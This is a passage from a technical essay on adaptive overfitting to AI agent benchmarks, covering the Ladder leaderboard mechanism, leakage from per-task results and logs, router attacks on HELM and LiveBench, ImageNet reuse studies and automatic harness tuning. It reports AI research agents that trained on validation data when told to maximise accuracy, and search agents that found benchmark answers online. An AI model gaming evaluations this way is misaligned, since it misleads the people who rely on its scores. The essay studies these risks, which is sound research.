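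Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and 7 improvements, and wanted all seven intervals to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. They divided the 5% risk equally among the intervals, so δ is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, for each. At the seventh improvement, N is C(49, 6), or 13,983,816, and ln(2N/δ) is 22.1. With 5,000 examples, the half-width of the interval is √(22.1/10,000), or 4.7 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for benchmarks the size of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

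| Improvement | Possible transcripts | 5,000 examples | 500 tasks | 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | ±2.4 points | ±7.5 points | ±17.8 points |
| 2nd | 49 | ±3.1 | ±9.8 | ±23.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | ±3.9 | ±12.4 | ±29.5 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 | ±14.9 | ±35.2 |

Restricting feedback helps a great deal. If the organiser had returned exact scores for the same 50 submissions on 500 tasks, the counting argument would have bounded the error only at about 56 points, instead of 14.9. But half of the 14.9 is already present at the first submission, before the developer has received any feedback, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

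A developer's progress between the first and the seventh improvement can be certified only if the two intervals do not overlap. This requires a measured gain of more than 7.1 points with 5,000 examples, 22.4 points with 500 tasks, and 53 points with 89 tasks.

Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter bound for pass-or-fail tasks, which helps most when scores are far from 50%. If the seventh improvement solved 90% of 500 tasks, this bound would raise the lower end of its interval from 75.1% to about 78.8%.

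The limit on improvements is essential because, without it, a developer could change the agent's behaviour on one task at a time and learn from each one-bit response whether the change helped.

### Agent benchmarks

All these mechanisms were most convincing with thousands of test items, and agent tasks are expensive. Runs in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments cost just under $2 on average. At that rate, 50 evaluations would cost about $46,000 with 500 tasks and about $460,000 with 5,000. Someone would also have to write and check the additional 4,500 tasks.

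Agents' scores also vary from run to run, which wastes the limited improvements. A team that submitted one unchanged agent 50 times would set about four records by luck, using up more than half of the seven allowed improvements. The statistical guarantee would still hold, because independent luck in each run is part of the sampling, but the team could run out of improvements before it had tried many new ideas. Requiring a minimum step would prevent some of these false improvements, as would averaging several runs of each agent, at several times the cost.

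None of the mechanisms protects tasks that developers can run themselves. The tasks and graders of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are public, so a team can measure every version of its agent privately and read the logs. Putting a Ladder on the official leaderboard would hide small differences between published entries but would not limit that private feedback. To limit it, the organiser would need to keep a hidden set of tasks and run the submitted agents on it.

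No agent leaderboard appears to use Thresholdout, the Ladder or one of their variants. One reason is the lack of hidden tasks, and another may be that organisers and entrants like frequent records. A Ladder with a step of 1 point would have left unreported many of the small rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

The closest practice combines secrecy, limits and replacement. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use business software, ranks entries on a closed set of scenarios. Under its policy, each team can have three named entries at a time, and the maintainers never reveal results on individual holdout scenarios, even to the team that submitted the run. With each major version, the maintainers move the old holdout into the ordinary closed set and write a new one. These rules limit feedback but give no numerical guarantee.

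Some developers restrict feedback inside their own tuning software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent using one part of a test suite and reports only the total pass rate on the rest. In its largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The paper treats this as evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain is a net of two cases. The other holdouts had only four to eight cases, so a single case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. The paper accepts that holdouts this small can reveal little beyond gross failure.

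Scientific competitions have more experience with such rules. The organisers of a drug-prediction contest in the DREAM series of biomedical challenges ran one round with a modified LadderBoot and a limit of one submission a day for 60 days, according to *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors*. A simpler arrangement is more common. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* describes a 2022 DREAM contest in which teams could submit 20 sets of predictions a week. The organisers used 13% of the test data for the public leaderboard and saved the other 87% for the final evaluation, which 28 teams entered.

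An agent benchmark that divided 500 tasks in the same way would have 435 unused tasks for its final evaluation. It could score 28 finished agents to within 9.0 points of their true scores with 95% confidence, compared with 14.9 points for the seventh improvement under the one-bit Ladder. But it could do so only once, because teams that saw the results could then adapt to those tasks too.

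## What per-task results and several rankings give away

The Ladder protects a leaderboard that publishes only the best score so far, but agent leaderboards publish far more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues run at Princeton, lists each agent's accuracy and dollar cost on nine benchmarks and offers a record of every call the agent made to its model. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified publish results for each task. These details help users choose an agent, but they also give the next developer more information about the test.

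### What a developer learns from each kind of feedback

A total score on 500 tasks carries at most 9 bits of information. It shows a team whether its last change helped, but not on which kinds of task. Five category scores, each covering 100 tasks, carry up to 33 bits and let a team combine the agents that lead in different categories.

Suppose ten agents each have a true score of 50% in each of five 100-task categories, with independent errors. The best overall score on the 500 tasks will be about 3.4 points too high on average. A developer who can see the category scores could instead build a router that sends each category to the agent that did best on it. The standard error on 100 tasks is 5 points, so the best score in each category is about 7.7 points too high on average. The router's overall score is therefore also about 7.7 points too high, while its true score is still 50%. Some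 agents really are better at some kinds of task, so routing can bring a real improvement, but the category scores alone don't show how much of the measured gain is real.

Per-task verdicts are the extreme case, in which every task is its own category. Liu and colleagues compared the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified and found that all ten had failed on only 51 of the 500 tasks. A lookup table that assigned each task to an entry known to have solved it would therefore score 89.8%, compared with 79.2% for the leaders in Xu and colleagues' data. No organiser would knowingly accept such an entry, but a developer can get part of the same gain in good faith, for instance by writing a special prompt for issues from one software project.

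Verdicts also show which tasks decide the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the results of 101 agents on Terminal-Bench, each with five attempts at all 89 tasks. The 39 tasks that agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time reproduced the full ranking almost exactly, with a rank correlation of about 0.98. Ndzomga wanted to make evaluation cheaper, but the same list would let a developer who wants to climb the leaderboard run private trials on fewer than half the tasks. Compiling the list from scratch by repeating all 44,945 attempts would cost roughly $83,000 at HAL's average cost per run.

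Cost figures reveal little about the tasks, but they give agents more ways to lead a leaderboard. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that one agent cost nine times as much as another although their accuracy differed by only two points. HAL therefore plots accuracy against cost and draws a line through the agents with the best accuracy for their cost. A cheap agent can be on that line without having the highest accuracy.

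Logs show why an agent failed, such as running out of time, lacking a tool or misreading an instruction. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that logs also include the grader's input, rubric and decision. These details help people check the grader, but they also help developers build agents to satisfy it. A log can run to millions of tokens, so its size in bits gives no useful limit on what a developer could learn from it.

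### Many ways to be best

Allouah and Duchi worked out how much several criteria cost in theory. They assume that an organiser holds n hidden items and measures d criteria, such as the error rates in d categories of task. An agent's profile is the list of its d true error rates. In each round a developer submits an agent and a user picks a weighting, which consists of d non-negative weights that add up to 1. Both may take account of everything the organiser has published so far. The organiser must then estimate the lowest weighted error among all agents submitted up to that point. If Rⱼ(s) is the true error of agent s on criterion j, the target in round t is

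min over s ≤ t of Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ(s).

The organiser succeeds if, with high probability, all k estimates are within ε of their targets. Allouah and Duchi call this the weighted leaderboard problem. With a single criterion, it is the problem the Ladder solves.

Under one fixed weighting, few submissions set a record by a clear margin. When users can choose the weighting, many more can, and each record makes the organiser release new information. Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three profiles:

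| Submission | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Equal weights | All weight on criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The second submission beats the first by 10 points under equal weights, and the third beats both by at least 30 points when only criterion 2 counts. A leaderboard that always used equal weights would have reported nothing about the third submission, but one that allows any choice of weights has to report something about all three.

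Frontier capacity measures how long this can continue. For a margin γ, it is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each profile beats all earlier ones by at least γ under some permitted weighting. For two criteria and a margin of 10 points, the three profiles show that the capacity is at least three.

The main theorem gives the number of hidden items the organiser needs in the worst case, for a fixed accuracy and confidence level. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of items grows only as log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the number of items grows as √k, the same rate as for answering every adaptive question accurately, so the Ladder loses its advantage. Between these two cases, the number of extra items that adaptivity requires grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

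The proof uses the leaderboard to answer arbitrary questions. To learn the population average of some quantity, an analyst takes the next profile in a well-separated sequence and shifts all its error rates slightly, in proportion to that quantity. The shift is small enough that the submission keeps its lead under its own weighting. An accurate leaderboard therefore has to report the shifted value, and the analyst can work out the average from it. This works once for each profile in the sequence, so a leaderboard with a large frontier capacity must answer many adaptive questions.

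A few criteria are enough because the capacity grows exponentially with their number. Allouah and Duchi place the profiles on a bowl-shaped surface, where each point is the lowest in the direction of its own weighting. Each added dimension multiplies the number of well-separated points that fit on the surface. In a simulation with 2,000 test items, 36 criteria were enough for 4,096 submissions to take the lead in turn. At the largest number of submissions, the error in the published values was more than four times the error with one fixed weighting.

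The √k requirement remains even if the organiser hides the scores and names only an approximately best agent for each weighting, because the analyst can submit pairs of agents and find the hidden value by binary search.

Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users can rank agents by only one criterion at a time, the frontier capacity is 1 + d⌊1/γ⌋, which grows only linearly with the number of criteria. For ten criteria and a margin of 5 points, it is 201. But an organiser who publishes every agent's category scores loses this benefit, because anyone can then compute any weighted mix of them.

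Allouah and Duchi also give the organiser a method called the Frontier Ladder. The organiser keeps the profiles published so far and checks whether a new one would beat them all by a margin under any permitted weighting, including weightings that nobody has requested yet. Checking only the current request, about criterion 1 for example, would miss an agent that always fails on criterion 1 but never fails on criterion 2, which a later user might ask about. When a new profile passes a noisy version of the check, the organiser publishes it with added noise. The number of items needed then grows roughly with the square root of the frontier capacity, which may be far smaller than k.

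The constants make this impractical for agent benchmarks. With two criteria and a tolerance of 10 points, the general bound allows about 160,000 published profiles. On a leaderboard with fewer submissions than that, the bound doesn't rule out publishing every profile.

### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the effect appears on real data by attacking saved results from HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. These benchmarks test language models, not agents, and have five to ten criteria each. They used the random-router attack again, this time with thousands of routers that chose between two models with complementary strengths, and a final router that followed the majority of the promising ones. Because the benchmarks publish results for each question, they could score every router without running a model.

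The experiment compared two restricted kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's score only when it set a new record for the overall average. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker never saw results for individual questions, so even Pareto feedback revealed less than the leaderboards of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

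The budget was 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the other three. In each of 250 trials, Allouah and Duchi randomly split the questions into a reused set that supplied the feedback and a held-out set that they consulted only afterwards. They recorded the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of this difference in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

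| Benchmark | Reused questions | Gap, Pareto | Gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

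No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The number of routers the attacker could see explains most of the difference between the two kinds of feedback. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed nearly 13,000 routers per trial on average, while scalar feedback revealed a total of two across all 250 trials.

Most of the scalar gap on LiveBench is probably sampling error. LiveBench had only 204 reused and 408 held-out questions, and on sets of that size a fixed model with a true score of 50% would show a gap of more than 7 points about one time in ten. On LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the two models in the routers already ranked first, so a router needed little luck to take first place. The extra gap under Pareto feedback, which ranged from 2.5 to 8.5 points, is better evidence because both attackers used the same routers and the same questions.

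A minimum margin, like the Ladder's step, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a submission to improve by more than half a point under some weighting lowered the false-winner rate to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Much larger margins also held back real improvements, and the error in the published scores began to rise again.

These attacks demonstrate a vulnerability, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often it affects ordinary development. Agent leaderboards don't receive 32,768 random routers, and Terminal-Bench had 101 agents when Ndzomga collected its results. To measure the ordinary risk, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later agents and then test whether the gains persist on fresh tasks. The result does weaken a popular reason for optimism. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond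 mainly to clear new records are in effect following the Ladder, but this protects them much less when every category, price range and weighting has its own record.

### The case for publishing anyway

Outsiders can check a leaderboard only if it publishes more than scores. Liu and colleagues needed per-task verdicts to show that neighbouring entries on SWE-bench Verified were statistically indistinguishable, and Xu and colleagues needed them to estimate how lucky the leaders had been. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that when a leaderboard gives only a model and its score, readers cannot tell real capability from leaked answers.

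Logs can sometimes separate the two. Scale Labs discovered from logs that search agents were finding benchmark answers on public dataset pages. Kapoor and colleagues used 2.5 billion tokens of logs to expose shortcuts and a faulty harness, then released them so that others could look for such behaviour. However, in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang and Qin (2026) confirmed contamination incidents in four of the nine HAL configurations they examined but could not establish that these had inflated any score.

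Ndzomga asks benchmark owners to publish a single file with one row for each agent and task, and argues that this requires no computation beyond the evaluation itself. That is true, but giving every later developer the same file also raises the risk of overfitting to the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) asks developers to publish their agents' search queries, retrieved addresses and intermediate evidence, and asks benchmark owners to strictly control access to the questions, but these requests conflict whenever the evidence contains the question.

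Kirgis and colleagues expect objections to open logs over contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. These measures could also limit adaptive overfitting, as long as the people who read the logs don't build agents for the leaderboard. Keeping those groups separate may be hard in a community-built benchmark, because the volunteers who know its tasks best may also want to compete.

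HAL uses a weaker barrier. To guard against contamination, Kapoor and colleagues encrypt the logs so that automated scrapers don't collect them for training data. But anyone can get the decryption script from their website, so developers can still study the logs.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are public, so withholding results would hide only how other teams' agents did. Publishing per-task results reveals much more when the tasks are hidden. One agent's pass/fail results on 500 hidden tasks carry up to 500 bits. Once a developer has seen them, the bit-counting bound on the next agent's error rises from 6.1 points to 59.

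## Why older benchmarks survived years of reuse

Researchers in image recognition reused the same test sets for about a decade before anyone measured the resulting overfitting on a large scale. The main measurements, from 2019, showed much less overfitting than is possible in the worst case.

### New images for old test sets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. A model has to assign each image to one of 10 classes in CIFAR-10 or one of 1,000 in ImageNet. The many developers who used these datasets commonly tuned their models on the test images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) reports that tens of thousands of papers used ImageNet.

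In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, paid online workers to check the labels, and kept 10,000. They then used the new images to test models from about a decade of research.

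Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting could cause such a drop, but so could harder images or sampling error. Sampling error can't explain much of it, because with 10,000 images it is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence.

To separate overfitting from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared models with one another. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If tuning had inflated their scores, their advantage over older models should have shrunk on new images. It grew instead. The new accuracies lay close to a straight line:

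CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7 points

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2 points

Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 images came with about 1.7 points on the new ones. The order of the models also barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but those two models' new scores were the same to one decimal place.

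A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images alone can produce it. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − c,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and c is a constant. A strong classifier then loses fewer points than a weak one, since fewer images are near the limit of its ability. The constant can be set from one old model on each benchmark and used to predict the rest. The table does this with random features, a method from before deep learning, and with AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

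| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Prediction from harder images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | (sets the constant) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | (sets the constant) |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
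| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% |

On CIFAR-10, harder images explain the new scores to within about half a point. On ImageNet, the later models scored 1 to 1.5 points lower than predicted. A little adaptive overfitting may have contributed, although sampling error in AlexNet's new score could explain much of the difference.

Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that the slope wouldn't reveal overfitting if any amount of tuning on a test set made every model lose about the same number of points. AlexNet's result makes this unlikely to explain most of the drop. Arora and Zhang point out that its developers worked on the 2010 version of the contest data and finished their paper before the 2012 contest began, so the 2012 images may not have influenced its design at all. It still lost 12.5 points, more than the best model did.

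Small changes in how images were selected had large effects on accuracy. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the online workers agreed that each photograph belonged to its class. When they kept only the images with the highest agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. When they matched the original level of agreement as closely as possible, it was 11.8 points lower. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels. A new test set built by hand can therefore differ from the original task population enough to change accuracy by more than any plausible amount of overfitting would.

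### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle organisers normally split one test set at random, show scores on the public part during the contest, and reveal scores on the private part only at the end. The two parts then differ only by chance, and contestants can adapt only to the public one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

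"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by plain accuracy. In nearly all of them, submissions with higher public scores also tended to have higher private scores. In most, the average difference between the two scores was within 2 percentage points, and it was negative as often as positive.

The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting. In a contest to predict which insurance options customers would buy, the leading entries scored about 1 point higher on the public data than on the private data. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private items, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in a single entry, but contestants had made 24,532 submissions. If two solutions had disagreed on 40% of the public items, as agents A and B did in the router example, that many random routers could have gained nearly 12 points.

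Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's. Across the four competitions with the most submissions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first entries. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but many contestants also use the same software libraries, so their errors are correlated and a few chance events can cause large gaps in many submissions.

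Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps between public and private scores. In one, the test data wasn't split randomly. Another had only 90 public test items, and two more had private test sets of 209 and 100 items. In the fifth, about 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as outliers, partly because the gap narrowed among the very best entries.

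The outliers, though, are the closest comparison for agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench is as small as the contest with 90 public items, and SWE-bench Verified draws on only a dozen projects, much as the brain recordings came from a few people. The reassuring result comes from competitions with much more data. Scores on sets as small as the outliers' are too noisy to show how much adaptation inflates them. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

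### Similar models make similar mistakes

Four compatible explanations for the mild overfitting have received the most attention. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) start from the fact that competing models often succeed and fail on the same images. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If models with the same accuracies had made mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%.

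The union bound doesn't account for the overlap between models' predictions. If two models agree on most images, a sample that overstates one's accuracy will usually overstate the other's, so testing the second adds little risk. For models fixed in advance with 75.6% accuracy, the union bound allows 257,397 models to be tested on 50,000 images before the risk that any accuracy estimate is off by more than 1 point exceeds 5%. Taking pairwise similarity into account allows about four times as many.

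The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. Arora and Zhang object that this independence is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold exactly, but think the real pattern of mistakes probably allows even more models.

The argument is harder to extend from fixed models to adaptive ones, because the proof then requires similarity among all the models a developer might have built in response to any possible scores. Nobody can observe all of those, and Mania and colleagues could measure only models that existed. In an automated search on CIFAR-10 that used earlier results to choose later designs, 20 randomly selected candidates agreed on 97.5% of images. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a sample of models from a single search.

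Similarity between agents also reduces, but does not eliminate, an attacker's gain. If agents A and B in the router example had agreed on 85% of the tasks instead of 60%, the attack would have added about 6 points instead of 11.5. It could have added at most 7.5 points, because the agents would have disagreed on only 75 tasks.

### Many possible answers

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, offer a different explanation for why ImageNet stayed useful for so long, which is that it has many classes. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one in a yes-or-no problem, but with 1,000 classes it still leaves 999 possibilities.

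They proved an upper limit on how far k scores can inflate accuracy on n items with m equally likely classes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is the larger of

√(k/(mn)) and k/n.

While the square-root term is larger, an attacker needs m times as many submissions for the same gain. Feldman and colleagues had an efficient attack that fell short of this limit, so the real protection could have been stronger. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, then found efficient attacks that reach the limit. Their attacks fix all the queries in advance and use the scores only to choose the final answer.

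The square-root term is larger only while the number of submissions, k, is below n/m. For ImageNet, with 50,000 images (n) and 1,000 classes (m), that threshold is 50 submissions. Beyond it, the limit grows in proportion to k, and 5,000 submissions could in principle inflate a score by about 10 points.

Real attackers also start with a decent model, which narrows the choices. The most effective attack that Feldman and colleagues tried on ImageNet took a model with about 75% accuracy and considered only its two most likely classes for each image, reducing 1,000 options to two. Even so, 5,000 queries raised accuracy by only about 3 points, and an honest developer is unlikely to find such a method by accident.

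Having many classes can't be the whole explanation, because Roelofs and colleagues found similarly little overfitting in Kaggle contests on yes-or-no questions, although they lacked the data to put error bars on those scores. The explanation also doesn't carry over well to agents. A developer who chooses between two existing agents for each task has only two options, even though an agent can write so many different programs in response to a bug report that guessing a correct one is hopeless.

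### Ignoring small changes

Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who respond only to clear new records are in effect following the Ladder. This would also explain the mild overfitting, since most failed attempts would leave no trace in later designs. But the explanation depends on habits that are hard to observe, because published papers mostly report successes and don't record which small differences influenced the next design. Recht and colleagues considered this explanation alongside the idea that standard training methods produce only a limited range of models, and found little evidence to favour either. A related proposal is that researchers mostly forget results more than a year or two old. Arora and Zhang similarly complain that it seems untestable and gives no guidance on how to spot overfitting.

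### Successful recipes are short

Arora and Zhang base their own explanation on the finished model instead of the process that led to it. If someone who knows nothing about the test set could rebuild the model from a short description, the bit-counting bound applies to the length of that description, no matter how many scores the developers saw along the way.

A neural network with millions of parameters can be described by its training recipe alone, because other researchers can follow the recipe from random starting values and reach similar accuracy. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created but, like Rip van Winkle, has slept ever since. The description must contain whatever this referee needs to reproduce the result. It can include "train with momentum 0.9" without explaining momentum, which was already well known, but it must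 explain Batch Normalization, because researchers invented that technique later and may have adopted it because it did well on benchmarks like this one.

Such a description of ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how the bits in English text were counted and whether the referee was allowed to know about AlexNet. The model's measured error was 4.49%, counting an image as correct if the right class was among the model's top five guesses. The upper bound on its true error was 7.39% with the shortest description and 9.49% with the longest.

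This is a real guarantee, which most earlier attempts did not give, but it depends on having 50,000 test images. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the general bit-counting formula would allow an error of about 55 percentage points for 426 bits and 85 for 1,032 bits. Agent harnesses may also need longer descriptions. At Arora and Zhang's rate of 10 bits per word, a 1,000-word prompt alone takes 10,000 bits.

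### Testing the explanations on AI research agents

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea of short recipes directly with AI agents, because a new agent starts with no memory of the last agent's work, while a human researcher can't forget a test set on demand. One agent, the explorer, worked on a machine-learning problem by training models and seeing their scores on a validation set, for up to several hundred attempts. A second agent then summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, received only this summary and the training data.

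The eight datasets included census tables, images and text. Six of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 25,000 examples, one had 50,000, and the language-modelling set had 5 million tokens. The explorer produced 41 improvements, and the reproducer matched 38 of them from the 32-token summary. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. With a blank summary, reproducers on the six datasets tested did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

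Some summaries were extremely dense. One described a language model with about 30 non-standard design choices. That summary still worked when cut to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and several other details.

Explorers that received only the one-bit Ladder feedback did at least as well on all eight datasets as those that saw full scores. This partly supports Blum and Hardt's explanation, because it shows that a developer can make good progress while ignoring everything except improvements. It doesn't show that human developers work this way.

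Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They told explorers to maximise validation accuracy by any means and let them read the validation examples and labels. On five of the tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and on two they added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than their result on held-out data.

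If those gains came from memorising particular examples, a short summary shouldn't be enough to reproduce them. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, and those 6 count as false alarms.

The test was good at catching gross overfitting, but its thresholds were too loose to catch mild overfitting. A reproducer counted as matching if the explorer beat it by no more than a relative 5%. For a model with 94% accuracy, that allows a shortfall of more than 4 points, which is larger than most of the adaptive overfitting measured on these benchmarks.

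The reproducers also knew far more than Rip van Winkle, Arora and Zhang's referee. One successful CIFAR-10 summary specifies a network with batch normalization, a technique the referee wouldn't recognise. The agents had learned from a literature whose methods were themselves tuned on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For those benchmarks, Bertran and colleagues split the standard evaluation images in half to make the validation and held-out sets. Any overfitting already built into the field's methods would raise scores on both halves equally, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the language model may have memorised validation data during training, and suggest repeating the work on datasets newer than the model.

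The formal guarantee is also much weaker than the results suggest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 validation examples, their bound on the reproducer's error is about 20 points. They consider it loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas the summaries use a small set of familiar terms. With 500 tasks, the same bound would be 62 points.

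### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and three of the 2019 studies, now regards model rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. His reason, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems presents it, is that accuracy figures seldom carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the order of the models often does. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material that resembles ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and found the same ranking as on ImageNet.

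The work of Recht and colleagues suggests that older benchmarks survived reuse because comparisons between models are more stable than individual scores. Changing how people select the test images can move every model's accuracy by 10 points or more, but in the same direction. Comparing two models cancels most of that change, along with any luck they share.

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The magazine reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

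Rankings are also reliable only when the differences between scores are large enough. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy. A few points of error hardly matter over such a range, but they matter a great deal near the top of a leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues note that when many contestants have nearly equal scores, noise alone can change their order between the public and final rankings. The leading entries on SWE-bench Verified have scores this close.

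### What the older benchmarks had in common

The cases with little overfitting had thousands of test examples and often tens of thousands. With that many examples, a developer gains less by selecting lucky results. The 200 random routers that add 11.5 points on 500 tasks would add only about 1.3 points on 50,000 tasks if the two agents again disagreed on 40% of them.

The examples in older benchmarks were also close to independent. Kaggle's organisers usually split their data at random, and most photographs in an image benchmark have little to do with one another. By contrast, tasks from the same software project share code, tests and conventions, so a trick that works on one may work on dozens. The Kaggle contest with seven human subjects shows that a test set of thousands can behave like a much smaller one.

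Finally, most of the feedback was a single number. Kaggle contestants saw a total score, and so did the explorers in the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are partial exceptions, because anyone could download the labels and study individual mistakes. Even so, papers usually compared models by overall accuracy. By contrast, agent developers routinely read the log of each failed task before changing the harness, and software that improves agents automatically can do the same after every run on a search set of a few dozen tasks.

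## When software tunes the agent to the benchmark

Until recently, developers revised harnesses by hand. Automatic harness evolution gives this job to a language model, the proposer, which edits the harness while the agent's own model stays the same. A typical method works like this:

1. Run the agent on every task in the search set.
2. Give the proposer the score, the verdict on each task and the logs.
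3. Let the proposer diagnose the failures and edit the harness.
4. Run the edited version on the same tasks.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the version with the highest score.

This loop resembles the analyst in the theory of adaptive data analysis more closely than any human developer does. The search set often has 50 tasks or fewer. The verdicts on 45 tasks carry 45 bits, enough to raise the bit-counting bound on the next score's error from 20 points to 62, and the logs carry far more information. Rounds are also cheap. Five rounds on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks take 445 runs, which would cost about $820 at the average cost per run in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, and no human has to read the logs. Keeping the highest-scoring version then adds selection bias.

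These conditions show only that the loop could overfit badly. Several groups have now measured how much it does.

### Five harnesses or five attempts

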